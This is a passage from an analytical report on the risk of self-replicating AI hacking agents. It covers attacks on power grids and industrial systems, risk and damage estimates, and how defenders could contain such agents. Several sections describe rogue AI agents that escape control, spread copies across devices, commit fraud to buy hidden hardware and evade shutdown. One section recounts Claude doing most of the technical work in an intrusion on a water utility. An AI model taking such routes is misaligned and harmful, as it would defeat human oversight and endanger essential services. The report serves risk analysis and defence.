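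Two attacks on Israeli targets illustrate the difference. At a food producer, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. ZionSiphon, a program aimed at water plants, deleted itself because of a programming error. Its developers had finished the code that spread it by USB stick, but not the code that would have interfered with the water supply.

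Many intruders get access and do little with it. For example, Kaspersky ICS CERT describes hackers who altered the fuel levels displayed by tank gauges at American gas stations, where the gauges were online without a password. Officials said the incidents caused no physical damage.

An AI agent could narrow this knowledge gap. Language models are trained on manuals and engineering textbooks, and an agent inside an office network could read a plant's own documents much faster than a person could. The hackers in Poland searched stolen email and files for material about control systems, which suggests they needed this kind of information.

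An attacker that has read about a plant but never practiced on it can still make a wrong guess that triggers the safety devices and alerts the staff. In 2017, hackers who had got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant accidentally shut the plant down, which led investigators to their malware.

### AI models and simulated control systems

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a cyber range called Cooling Tower that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed to complete its seven steps. Claude Mythos Preview had also failed, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Both models got stuck on the ordinary computers they had to get through to reach the control system, so their failures are weak evidence about whether they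 could attack industrial equipment.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. As on AISI's other ranges, nobody was defending the network, and the model started with access to it. Success there does not mean a model could damage a real plant, which has safety devices and staff. But the improvement took only about a month and came from an update to an existing model, so a failure on such a test can soon be out of date.

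OpenAI's Astra models later completed the Zero Energy range, which, despite its name, imitates the office network of a research company and has nothing to do with energy (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). The result is still relevant because ordinary computers had stopped the earlier models on Cooling Tower.

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* that their own AI system placed in the top ten of a 48-hour industrial security contest with more than 1,000 teams. The contest tested skills such as analyzing malware and network records, which are useful to both defenders and attackers.

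Real intrusions have been less dramatic. In January 2026 an unknown hacker broke into the office network of the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, and used Claude for most of the technical work. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the hacker had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment. Claude found a server that connected the office to the control system, identified it as important and researched the supplier's documents. It then tried many passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that the hacker reached the control system.

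Dragos concluded that current models did not give attackers new abilities against industrial systems, but made those systems easier for intruders to notice. It based that judgment on models from before the Cooling Tower result. Even without new abilities, an agent that spread through thousands of office networks and recognized control systems would find many that human intruders had overlooked.

### How a local failure becomes a blackout

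An attacker might cause a large blackout by disconnecting equipment at a bad moment, without destroying any power stations. A grid must balance generation and demand from second to second and keep the voltage within limits everywhere. When a line or power station disconnects, others have to make up for the loss. If this pushes them past their limits, their protection relays disconnect them too. Engineers call this a cascading failure. Operators run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one major component, but several losses in quick succession can overwhelm it.

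On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power without any cyberattack. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, calls it Europe's most significant power system event in more than two decades (*28 April Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2025). Its investigators blamed a combination of factors, including grid oscillations and gaps in voltage control (*28 April 2025 Blackout*). As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to avoid damage. Some had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and more generators disconnected.

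The cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off roughly 31,500 megawatts of demand, according to figures from Digital Substation, a trade publication. No operator could have diagnosed and corrected the problem by hand in that time.

A cascade would multiply the effect of a small intrusion, but it is hard for an attacker to plan because the same disconnection might cause a blackout one day and go unnoticed another. An agent that disconnected equipment at random would usually cause local outages, but it could also cause a cascade that nobody intended.

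### Restarting the grid

Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, engineers begin with the few that can start without outside power, such as some hydroelectric plants. They connect a short stretch of line and a little demand, then add more of both. If they add too much demand at once, the restarted section can fail again. Finally, they synchronize the separate sections and join them.

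Portugal took 12 hours to restore its grid and Spain took 16. Both had working control systems, and Spain could also draw power from France and Morocco. If an agent had disabled grid computers in several countries, neighbors might have no power to spare. Engineers would also have to work out which computers were safe to use, or coordinate by telephone while the phone network's backup batteries ran down. A restart could then take days, though no modern grid has attempted one under these conditions.

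A blackout would also switch off many of the machines running the agent, since most offices and homes have no backup generator. An agent whose only goal was to keep spreading would therefore have a reason to avoid disrupting the grid, as it would with communications networks.

### Replacing large transformers

Damage to large transformers would last much longer than a blackout. They raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again near towns. They can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build most of them to order. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the American president, reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks (about one and a half to four years) for new ones. Utilities keep some spares, but a spare has to suit the site, and moving one can require special rail cars and trucks.

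No cyberattack is publicly known to have destroyed a large transformer. Overheating or internal faults normally trigger protective devices, some of which are mechanical, so software cannot control them. Losing one transformer also rarely causes a long outage, since operators can usually send power by another route. The serious danger would be damage to many transformers at once, because factories could not replace them quickly. Causing that damage would require the hardest kind of attack to succeed at many sites.

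### Does variety still protect the grid?

Energy companies use equipment from many makers, installed over several decades and configured differently at each site, so attack code written for one substation often has no effect at another. Industroyer affected one substation, and Stuxnet damaged only the plant it targeted. This variety has long been a good reason to doubt that a single worm could black out a continent.

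An adaptive agent would weaken this protection, as it would on office networks. In Poland, for instance, the hackers failed to connect to one make of motor controller at the smaller heating plant, probably because they had not studied it enough. An agent could have looked up the device and tried again. Thousands of replicas could do this work at once, whereas a team of human specialists has to choose a few targets.

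Most of the affected Polish farms used the same family of controllers, and all of them had the same type of firewall. CERT Polska says that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at many sites. An attacker who learns one password may therefore be able to enter dozens of sites.

Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries add a newer shared weakness, because manufacturers and service companies often manage many of them over the internet. Continental Europe's grid keeps enough fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, the output of about 600,000 home solar systems of 5 kilowatts each. An agent would struggle to capture that many systems one by one. But a 2025 study by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe found that more than a dozen manufacturers each had well over 3,000 megawatts of inverters installed, the devices that connect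 solar panels to the grid. A break-in at one manufacturer's management service might reach as much capacity as hundreds of thousands of separate break-ins.

The 3,000-megawatt figure is only a rough threshold for a blackout. Reserves replace lost power, but they can't fix every voltage problem, as Spain's blackout showed. On the other hand, manufacturers' installed capacity overstates how much power an intruder could cut off, since solar panels rarely all produce full power at once and some have no remote connection.

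One agent is still unlikely to be able to destroy equipment across many grids, because plants differ and each requires its own engineering knowledge. These differences offer much less protection against simultaneous short outages, which may need only a stolen password and a command to disconnect. Dubber and Lazar expect military agents to target electricity, fuel and water, and they argue for keeping non-digital backups. The Ukrainian recoveries support their argument, since crews restored power using switches that the hackers could not control remotely.

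## How much damage could an outbreak do, and how likely is it?

A destructive worm built with AI's help could plausibly cost tens of billions of dollars, and about $100 billion in a bad case. GovAI's estimate of how likely that is is the best available, but it is very uncertain and does not cover agents that choose their own attacks as they spread. Dubber and Lazar argue that such agents could cause a catastrophe, but they give no probability.

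### GovAI's risk model

Halstead and Righetti estimate the expected annual damage from the first major worm that wipes, encrypts or corrupts data. They leave out later worms because the first could prompt better security or inspire imitators.

They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they estimate C, the chance that its members could build such a worm within a year, and W, the chance that at least one of them would release it if able. The chance of an attack from class i is then

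pᵢ = Cᵢ × Wᵢ

and the chance of at least one attack from any class is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Each bracket is the chance that one class does not attack, so multiplying them gives the chance of a year with no attack. Expected yearly damage is P times the damage an attack would do. For example, a 20% chance of an attack that does $10 billion in damage gives an expected yearly damage of $2 billion.

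The table applies this to Halstead and Righetti's median estimates, assuming no further progress in AI. They split C into the ability to develop an elite exploit and the ability to do the rest of the work.

| Type of attacker | Could develop an elite exploit | Could do the rest | Would release the worm if able | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 0% | 1% | 99% | About 0% |
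| Individual professional hackers | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | Under 0.01% |
| Organized groups | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Capable states | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these give a 4% chance of an attack each year, or one attack every 24 years. The same calculation gives 38% with the median answers of the experts Halstead and Righetti surveyed and 26% with those of the superforecasters. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying medians, whereas Halstead and Righetti ran simulations over the whole range of each estimate.

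An estimate based on the historical record falls between these figures. Two such worms appeared between 2009 and 2025, which Halstead and Righetti translate into a 13% chance per year and expected damage of roughly $1 billion a year. But both worms followed the same leak, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The experts' 38% looks too high, since it implies an attack every two or three years, more often than the record shows.

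The model has no separate term for the number of attackers in each class, and it assumes that everyone in a class is equally able. It can therefore greatly understate the risk from large classes. Suppose ten professional hackers want to release a worm, and each has an independent 2% chance of being able to. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18%, but the model would give 2%. Halstead and Righetti say that in retrospect a separate term might have been better.

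### Adding better AI to the model

To estimate the effect of AI, Halstead and Righetti assume that it lets a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers develop elite exploits, and that anyone can download the models without safeguards. They then re-estimate each class's abilities and subtract the original expected damage from the new one.

Expected damage from the first major worm therefore rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Each group's estimates are highly uncertain, with the top of the 90% range between 10 and 100 times the bottom. The groups also disagree about which attackers the added risk would come from.

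How much AI raises the chance of an attack depends largely on whether it also helps with the rest of the work. If 25% replaces 0.1% in the table's row for professional hackers and nothing else changes, their yearly chance of an attack rises to 1.7%. If AI also did everything else needed to build the worm, the chance would rise to 21%.

### What the survey participants forecast

Halstead and Righetti also asked participants for overall forecasts for 2026, in case the model itself was wrong.

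| Median forecast for 2026 | Without better AI | With better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage: experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The 12% and 5% follow from the reported increases of 3.5 and 3 times.

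Halstead and Righetti consider the figures of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. Small worms are unlikely to explain the gap because the largest attacks should account for most of the damage.

Very unlikely disasters may explain part of it. The median participant in both groups put the chance of total damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at about 0.1%, even without better AI. That small chance adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to expected yearly damage. Nobody has data that could distinguish a 0.1% chance of such an event from a 0.01% chance, so the dollar totals are much less reliable than the finding that better AI would roughly triple the chance of a $10 billion attack.

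Even that finding is based on few people's answers. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first survey, in July and August 2025, and two of the experts completed only a shorter version. A second survey, in December 2025 and January 2026, covered only attackers' abilities and willingness, and its medians were used for the experts' 38% in the risk model. Only four of its 17 participants were experts, so one person could have shifted that figure considerably. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, and participants had no chance to discuss their answers.

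Both surveys ended before Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. The forecasts in the right-hand column of the table still apply, and are now more relevant, because they already assume that AI has gained a dangerous ability.

### Where the $100 billion figure comes from

The estimate of about $100 billion in damage from a worst-case version of the 2017 worms is a judgment based on several crude calculations. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, with the number of infections doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. Halstead and Righetti calculate that if it had kept spreading at that pace for another 12 hours, with no patch available, it would have reached 248 million computers and caused $2.2 trillion of damage.

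They consider this far too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of new targets and defenders disconnect machines. Damage also grows more slowly than the number of infections, because a company that stops work when a tenth of its computers fail loses much less when the rest fail.

Two more calculations start from Ukrainian officials' claims about NotPetya. The finance minister said it cost Ukraine 0.5% of the country's output. A worm that cost the whole world the same share would do $408 billion in damage. Replacing 5% of the world's two billion computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion, not counting lost business. Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, apparently by mistake.

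Their last source is a set of scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019. In the mildest, ransomware that spreads by email encrypts about 30 million computers at 250,000 companies and costs $85 billion. The two more severe versions cost $159 billion and $193 billion. Lloyd's assumes a cost of less than $3,000 per computer, compared with about $17,000 in the estimate for NotPetya. This gap is another reason to doubt the trillion-dollar figure.

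Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm released today. Security has improved since 2017. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 user whom WannaCry had infected, and modern security software can react to suspicious behavior even when it does not recognize the attack. But nobody outside a few intelligence agencies knows how well these defenses would work against the best attackers.

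### What the forecasts leave out

The forecasts do not cover agents like the Toronto worm, and including them could raise or lower the figures. Such agents do not need elite exploits, which would make an outbreak more likely. But they would spread more slowly, so they might do less damage before defenders reacted.

Halstead and Righetti also leave out physical damage, networks of hijacked devices, and worms that do harm only by flooding networks with traffic. Their figures therefore don't include the cost of a blackout, another attack like the one on Dyn, or another worm like Slammer.

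These figures cover only economic losses, which can be a poor measure of harm to people. Average incomes in the other countries that NotPetya hit were often 10 to 20 times Ukraine's, so the same loss in dollars generally meant more hardship for a Ukrainian. Halstead and Righetti suspect that most of the harm to people was in Ukraine, even if most of the dollar losses were elsewhere.

The researchers behind the Toronto AI worm make a stronger claim. They call the risk to energy, finance, communications and other services "enormous", according to Scientific American. But their experiment measured how far a worm could spread through a test network, not how much damage it would do.

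### The argument for a catastrophe

Dubber and Lazar use the American judge Richard Posner's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers events of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses, often including losses that can't be measured in money. Posner put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the scale.

Dubber and Lazar first argue that fully autonomous military hacking agents are technically feasible. They use a standard description of cyberattacks that has seven stages, from studying the target to carrying out the attack's final purpose. In 2025 they found AI tools that could already do every stage except the last independently or nearly so, and they concluded that the main work left was to combine the tools reliably. Events in 2026 support this. OpenAI's agents directed an attack on a real company for days, and its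 Astra models got through a well-protected test network. Neither case involved sabotage, the stage Dubber and Lazar thought least advanced.

They then claim that states will build such agents, aim them at infrastructure and deploy them too early, and that one will eventually get out of control. The motives they describe are real, but states also have reasons to hold back. For example, Halstead and Righetti point out that a state that wants to destroy something often has more effective weapons. There is little public evidence to test this prediction about governments.

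A physical weapon that escapes human control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas software can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar therefore think such agents would resist containment in ways that no physical system can. An agent could also divide its model among machines in different countries and keep spare copies of each part, so that the remaining machines could replace whatever defenders removed. They concede that slow and unreliable connections would limit this approach, and in 2025 they thought it was probably a few years away. Anthropic has since used TV boxes to show that a model can be divided among cheap devices, but it ran at a speed that would make hacking very slow.

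Finally, Dubber and Lazar claim that an agent built to attack electricity, water and fuel could cause catastrophic losses if nobody could fully remove it. This is the weakest step in their argument. The agent would have to hide to survive, but each attack would reveal some of its copies and give operators a reason to disconnect their equipment and work by hand. Their main evidence of damage is the $14 billion that they attribute to the 2017 worms, which is far below Posner's scale. They show that a catastrophe is conceivable without superhuman AI, but not how an agent would keep essential services down long enough to cause one.

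### What Dubber and Lazar propose

Dubber and Lazar want governments and researchers to keep such agents from spreading to more groups. They advise governments on leaks and proxy groups, and ask researchers to weigh the risks before publishing the weights or training code of models that can hack on their own. In some cases they prefer staged publication or sharing only with trusted partners.

They also want better ways to detect and disable an agent that is already loose. One is monitoring software that learns the normal activity of a power or water company and flags anything unusual. They suggest that telecom and cloud companies help look for signs of replication across many networks, and that researchers study how to feed an agent corrupted data so it makes mistakes.

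To limit the damage, they also recommend network segmentation, manual controls, and paper or other non-digital backups of critical records. They acknowledge that much of this is old advice that companies have neglected because of its cost. These measures are still the easiest to justify, because they also help against human hackers and ordinary faults. Corrupting an agent's data is a more speculative idea, and no study of replicating agents has tested it.

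### Recovery from past worms

Societies have recovered from every worm so far, including those that infected tens of millions of computers. This is good evidence that most outbreaks end without lasting harm, but weaker evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. Even if the chance of a catastrophic worm were 11% every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 25 years.

Recovery has also depended partly on luck. NotPetya came close to wiping all of Maersk's data. According to Halstead and Righetti, one backup server that controlled access to the company's network survived in Ghana because a power cut had hit the area shortly before the attack.

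How people recovered from past outbreaks is more informative than how often they did. They restored data from backups, worked by hand and got help from organizations the worm had not reached. An AI agent could slow recovery by reinfecting cleaned machines through another route, and a very wide outbreak would leave fewer people free to help. But the agent could not erase a backup disconnected from every network, or stop an engineer from closing a manual switch. Past recoveries therefore give strong reason to doubt that an outbreak would do permanent harm, but much weaker reason to doubt that it could cause weeks of disruption.

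### Attackers who would harm themselves

Another argument is that nobody sensible would release an agent that might also harm them. Halstead and Righetti take this argument seriously when the attacker is a state. They note that Russia has not released another destructive worm since NotPetya damaged Russian companies, although they cannot tell whether that damage is why.

A government that would not otherwise use a destructive worm might do so in a war. One estimate draws on forecasts that put the yearly chance of war between the most capable states at 0.4% to 4%. It assumes a 20% to 50% chance that one of them would use such a worm in that war, which gives a yearly risk of 0.1% to 2%.

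Fear of harming themselves deters only attackers who foresee the harm and care about it. Halstead and Righetti say NotPetya's makers did not foresee the damage it did to Russian companies. One individual hacker who did not care about the harm would be enough to start an outbreak.

The reply is even weaker against Dubber and Lazar, because in their scenario nobody decides to start the outbreak. A government might lose control of an agent it built for limited use. Or it might build one to retaliate after an enemy has destroyed the government, when nobody would be left to worry about the consequences.

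### Would AI help defenders more?

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws, so better AI could in principle make worms less likely. Halstead and Righetti think whether it does depends on timing. AI speeds up finding flaws and writing exploits and patches, but it speeds up installing patches much less. Attackers therefore gain most in the period between a patch's release and its installation.

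That period is shorter than it used to be. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021, owners patched about 80% of servers within 10 days and more than 92% within 23 days. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of widely used software now probably install a patch within two weeks to three months. They expect a model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws to raise the risk for about that long after its release, unless patching gets faster.

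Defenders gain an advantage later on, because software makers can use AI to remove flaws before they sell a product. Halstead and Righetti estimate that this would begin to help after 6 to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones. They also cite an estimate that open-weight models are about six months behind the leading ones. If both estimates are right, attackers could have an unrestricted model just as safer software starts to arrive.

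The risk also depends on who gets the better AI. If it helped only the most capable states to write exploits, while software makers used it to fix flaws, the number of worms might fall even if attacking became easier relative to defending. Those states rarely want to release a worm. AI that gives thousands of individuals the same ability is more dangerous, because some of them want to release one.

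The long-term advantage for defenders would be smaller against an adaptive agent, which could still exploit factory-set passwords and old devices that no longer get updates. AI can help the owners of such devices in other ways, such as by detecting an intrusion, as it did at Hugging Face. But the organizations with the weakest equipment are often the least able to pay for that help.

### Costly, systemic and catastrophic outcomes

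Lawmakers and AI companies disagree on how much damage counts as catastrophic. Halstead and Righetti note that California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, sets the threshold at $1 billion, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion of damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry roughly reached California's threshold and NotPetya easily passed it, but neither came near OpenAI's.

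The table grades outcomes by their effects on people and services, because financial losses alone do not show whether a society can cope. Losses of $10 billion spread over thousands of unrelated companies are easier to absorb than the same losses from the failure of a payment system that everyone needs.

| Outcome | What happens | Closest precedent | Evidence for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | Many organizations lose data or income, but others can do their work | WannaCry | Strong, if the agent can enter enough poorly protected networks |
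| Systemic | Shared services fail together, which harms people and companies with no infected computers | NotPetya in Ukraine | Moderate, mostly from human attacks and accidents |
| Catastrophic | Very many people die, or essential services stay down across large regions for weeks or longer | No known cyberattack | Weak, with no estimate of the probability |

A damaging outbreak would not require any further breakthrough in hacking. Conventional worms have caused several damaging outbreaks, and AI agents have already broken into the kinds of neglected machines they would infect first. The amount of damage would depend on how many such machines the agent could find and whether it was trying to cause harm.

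The evidence for a systemic outcome is less direct, but it comes from real events. The attack on Kyivstar, the CrowdStrike fault and the failure at Rogers all harmed people whose own computers were working. An agent would need to reach only one supplier of that importance to have a similar effect. It is uncertain whether an agent could get in and stay long enough while a security team was trying to remove it.

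To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to keep power, water or other essential services off across large regions while staff tried to restore them by hand. Skilled human hackers spent months preparing the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, but crews restored power within six hours.

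## How could a spreading agent be stopped?

Defenders would have to detect the agent, find and cut off what it depends on, clean the infected machines and prevent it from returning. They could probably stop an agent that needs accounts with AI companies or a few powerful machines. Removing every copy from neglected household devices could take years. Nobody has yet had to stop a self-replicating AI agent outside a laboratory, so most of the evidence comes from conventional worms and botnets.

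AI companies are building emergency shutdown systems, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't know whether these would stop a system designed to evade them.

### Finding the agent and what it depends on

The Toronto worm left several signs a security team could look for. It made outgoing connections through unusual network ports, added its own login keys to captured machines, and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues warn that a criminal's worm might not leave these signs.

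Researchers can also detect an agent without knowing what it looks like, by monitoring internet addresses that no real computer uses. Nobody has much reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that does is probably searching for victims. This works best against worms that try addresses at random. An agent that chooses its targets from a company's own records might never contact an unused address, but it might attack a decoy machine that the company had listed in those records.

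A decoy can also give investigators a copy of the agent to study. They need to know where the model runs, which accounts it uses, and how the copies communicate. The harness and instructions should reveal much of this, but not how the agent will break into its next target, because the model chooses a method only when it reaches that target.

Investigators also need to know whether a person is directing the agent. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need.

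### Cutting off each design

| Design | What to cut off first | What could keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained agent | Captured machines with suitable GPUs | One missed machine, which holds a complete copy |
| Shared-model worm | Captured GPU machines and the connections to them | Another GPU machine that the remaining copies can reach |
| Personality self-replicator | Accounts with the model provider, server company and payment firm | New accounts, or an open-weight model |
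| Text worm | The assistants' ability to forward text and act on it | A copy of the text in a saved file or an assistant's memory |

Closing accounts should work best against a personality self-replicator. Its harness normally sends the agent's instructions to the model provider with each request, so the provider could search for other accounts sending the same text. The search becomes harder if the copies alter their instructions. Providers would also have to warn each other, or the agent could move from one to the next.

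A shared-model worm needs no accounts, but defenders could follow the requests from weak devices to the GPU machines that answer them. They should isolate as many of those machines as possible at the same time, because any left connected could take over the requests.

Every copy of a self-contained agent needs a suitable GPU, so data center operators could find many copies by looking for unexpected models and large file transfers. But each copy can work alone, so any that operators fail to isolate could still spread.

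Dividing a network into segments helps against both designs. Every machine in the Toronto network could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. In a segmented network, an agent on a receptionist's computer might reach other office computers but not the servers that hold backups or run AI models.

Owners also need to change stolen passwords, because copies of the agent may share them, as copies of the Toronto worm did. They should do this from a clean computer, since an agent might read new passwords typed on an infected one.

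Patching helps against any agent that breaks in through software flaws, but not against a personality self-replicator that rents its servers.

The operator of AI assistants infected by a text worm can stop them from forwarding messages automatically, then delete the malicious text everywhere they have stored it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that deleting the original email does not remove instructions already saved in an agent's memory. The paper gives an example, based on assumed infection rates rather than an experiment, in which two groups of agents infect each other. Without controls, 100 infected agents would infect about 109 more on average, so the text would keep spreading. Isolating the agents and controlling what they can save would reduce that to about 38, and the outbreak would die out.

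### Why one patch or one seized server might not be enough

A single patch can stop a conventional worm that uses one flaw. If the infected machines get their commands from a server, police or security companies can also stop those commands by seizing the server.

An adaptive agent may have neither weakness. The Toronto worm could try to exploit many flaws, including newly published ones, which gave it full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It also needed no command server, because it ran its model on captured machines.

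Mozi, a conventional botnet, shows how long malware can last without a central server. It appeared in 2019 and infected routers, video recorders and similar devices, which passed the malware and its instructions directly to each other. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that removed the infection from devices, and many people considered Mozi finished.

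Roughly two years later, *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day. Nobody seemed to be running the botnet. The devices were still passing around the same five sets of instructions, and the newest flaw they exploited dated from 2022. Half of the infections lasted less than about 10 hours, but new ones replaced them. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses jumped from 4 to 1,014, possibly because customers had connected old devices.

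Mozi has a weak point in its few long-lived devices. Just 83 devices stayed active throughout the measurements, and 71% of the others had listed at least one of them as a contact. Mohammed and colleagues think removing such devices could seriously disrupt the network. The captured GPU machines might be a similar weak point in a shared-model worm.

### What the Conficker response achieved

The response to Conficker is the best-documented attempt to contain a worm through worldwide cooperation. Microsoft released a patch on October 23, 2008, and the worm appeared four weeks later. By January, about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch, according to an estimate in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

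Every day, the Conficker worm generated a list of 250 web addresses that infected computers would contact for instructions. Its creators needed to register only one of them, so defenders had to block all 250. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, which let them calculate future addresses. Microsoft, security companies, academics and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, then formed a working group to register or block the addresses first.

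Conficker's creators responded in early 2009 with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 domains, such as .com and the national domains. The group had less than three weeks to arrange with organizations in over 100 countries to block these addresses. It mostly succeeded, although small mistakes helped the creators move nearly a million computers to the new version. Those computers could also pass updates directly to each other. In April the creators installed a program on them that sold fake antivirus software.

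The group's members considered the blocking their greatest success because it kept most infected computers out of the creators' control. The blocking worked because the computers needed outside instructions to do anything new, whereas an AI agent that carried its own model would not.

### What the response left infected

The Conficker Working Group said its biggest failure was not getting infected computers cleaned. A year after Conficker appeared, the worm was still on between 5 and 13 million machines. Some versions turned off security software and blocked websites that offered help. People also saved their files on USB drives before cleaning a computer, then reinfected it when they plugged the drive back in. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, built a "vaccination" tool after organizations reported that cleaned computers were reinfected when they restarted.

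*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the cleanup by recording infected computers' attempts to reach the blocked addresses. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up programs in which internet providers told customers about infections and helped remove them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up Conficker faster than others. Providers may have given it low priority because the working group had already disabled it. Two North American providers that warned their customers said some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were soon reinfected.

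Unlicensed software made a much clearer difference. After adjusting for technological development, countries where it was common had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user at the peak as countries where it was rare. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. Asghari and colleagues conclude that updates and cleanup tools that run automatically are among the strongest defenses.

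An AI agent on cheap household devices would be harder to remove in this way, because many of those devices never receive updates. At the median rate of cleanup, a Conficker infection lasted about two years. Conficker's botnet had been disabled, and people would presumably respond faster to an active threat, but to stop an agent that doubled every three days, they would have to remove infections almost 200 times as fast.

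### Agents that find and repair weaknesses

AI can also help owners fix the software flaws an agent would use to spread. In August 2025, the US Defense Department's research agency held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 and repaired 43 of the 70 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software.

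Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses. A network owner could run such an agent on its own machines, where it might find reused passwords and bad configurations as well as missing patches. This would be most useful against an adaptive attacker, which looks for the same weaknesses.

Repairs take longer when a mistake could stop a hospital or a bank from working. Guan and colleagues therefore want tools that check patches automatically and predict how long each will take to prepare. Their worm took about five days to reach half the test network, so an owner who could test and install patches within a day would have had time to protect many machines. The researchers expect this margin to shrink as models become faster.

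A defensive agent also creates a new risk, because it needs extensive access to many machines and an intruder who took control of it could get the same access. Owners can reduce this risk by letting the agent find weaknesses and propose repairs, while a separate program with fewer rights installs those a person has approved. Human approval would slow the repairs, so owners might require it only for their most important systems.

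### The hazards of a counter-worm

Since many owners never clean their machines, defenders might consider a counter-worm, a program that breaks into infected machines without permission, removes the agent and fixes the flaw that let it in. One such program, the Welchia worm, appeared in August 2003. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. But Welchia generated so much traffic while searching for computers that it disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' network and Air Canada's check-in system.

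A counter-worm can crash the machines it is meant to repair, which would be dangerous in a hospital or power station. Criminals could capture a copy and reuse its exploits. Security teams might waste time fighting it because they could not tell it from the attack. Its operators might lack the legal authority to enter the machines, particularly in another country.

Vermeer, of the American policy research organization RAND, considers two AI versions of a counter-worm in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). "Digital vermin" would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, but it would also take that power from the machines' owners. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

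A hunter/killer could have an advantage because its operators could run it on whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it captured. But it might need a lot of independence to defeat an adaptable opponent, which would make it harder to control. If its operators lost control, they would have two spreading agents to stop. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other last-resort measures in the study, but calls them highly speculative.

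Repair agents that owners invite onto their own networks avoid most of these problems. But they can't reach the machines of owners who do nothing, which is where a spreading agent would probably survive longest.

### Could rogue agents evade shutdown?

In November 2024, METR argued that a large population of rogue agents might be able to avoid shutdown. The agents in its scenario rely less on hacking than the worms in the laboratory tests do. They earn money, use it to rent or buy computing power, and run more copies of themselves.

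METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents earning money, acquiring hardware and hiding it. It estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for fraud that uses fake business emails to trick companies into making payments. They could buy hardware through front companies or use ordinary gaming GPUs. After consulting experts, METR concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their computers by spreading them over many separate sites.

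One objection to METR's view is that the agents would have to do too many things well, including committing fraud, moving money, managing hardware and staying anonymous for months. A single mistake could lead investigators from one site to others. Supporters respond that the agents could work in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that discovering one would not expose the rest. Governments have found it very hard to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks with this kind of structure.

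Critics also expect defenders to gain an advantage over time. Once governments recognized the threat, they could control sales of advanced chips more strictly, leaving the agents with aging hardware while defenders used newer models. This is plausible for the most capable agents but less convincing for small ones, because small models are improving and can run on hardware that people already own.

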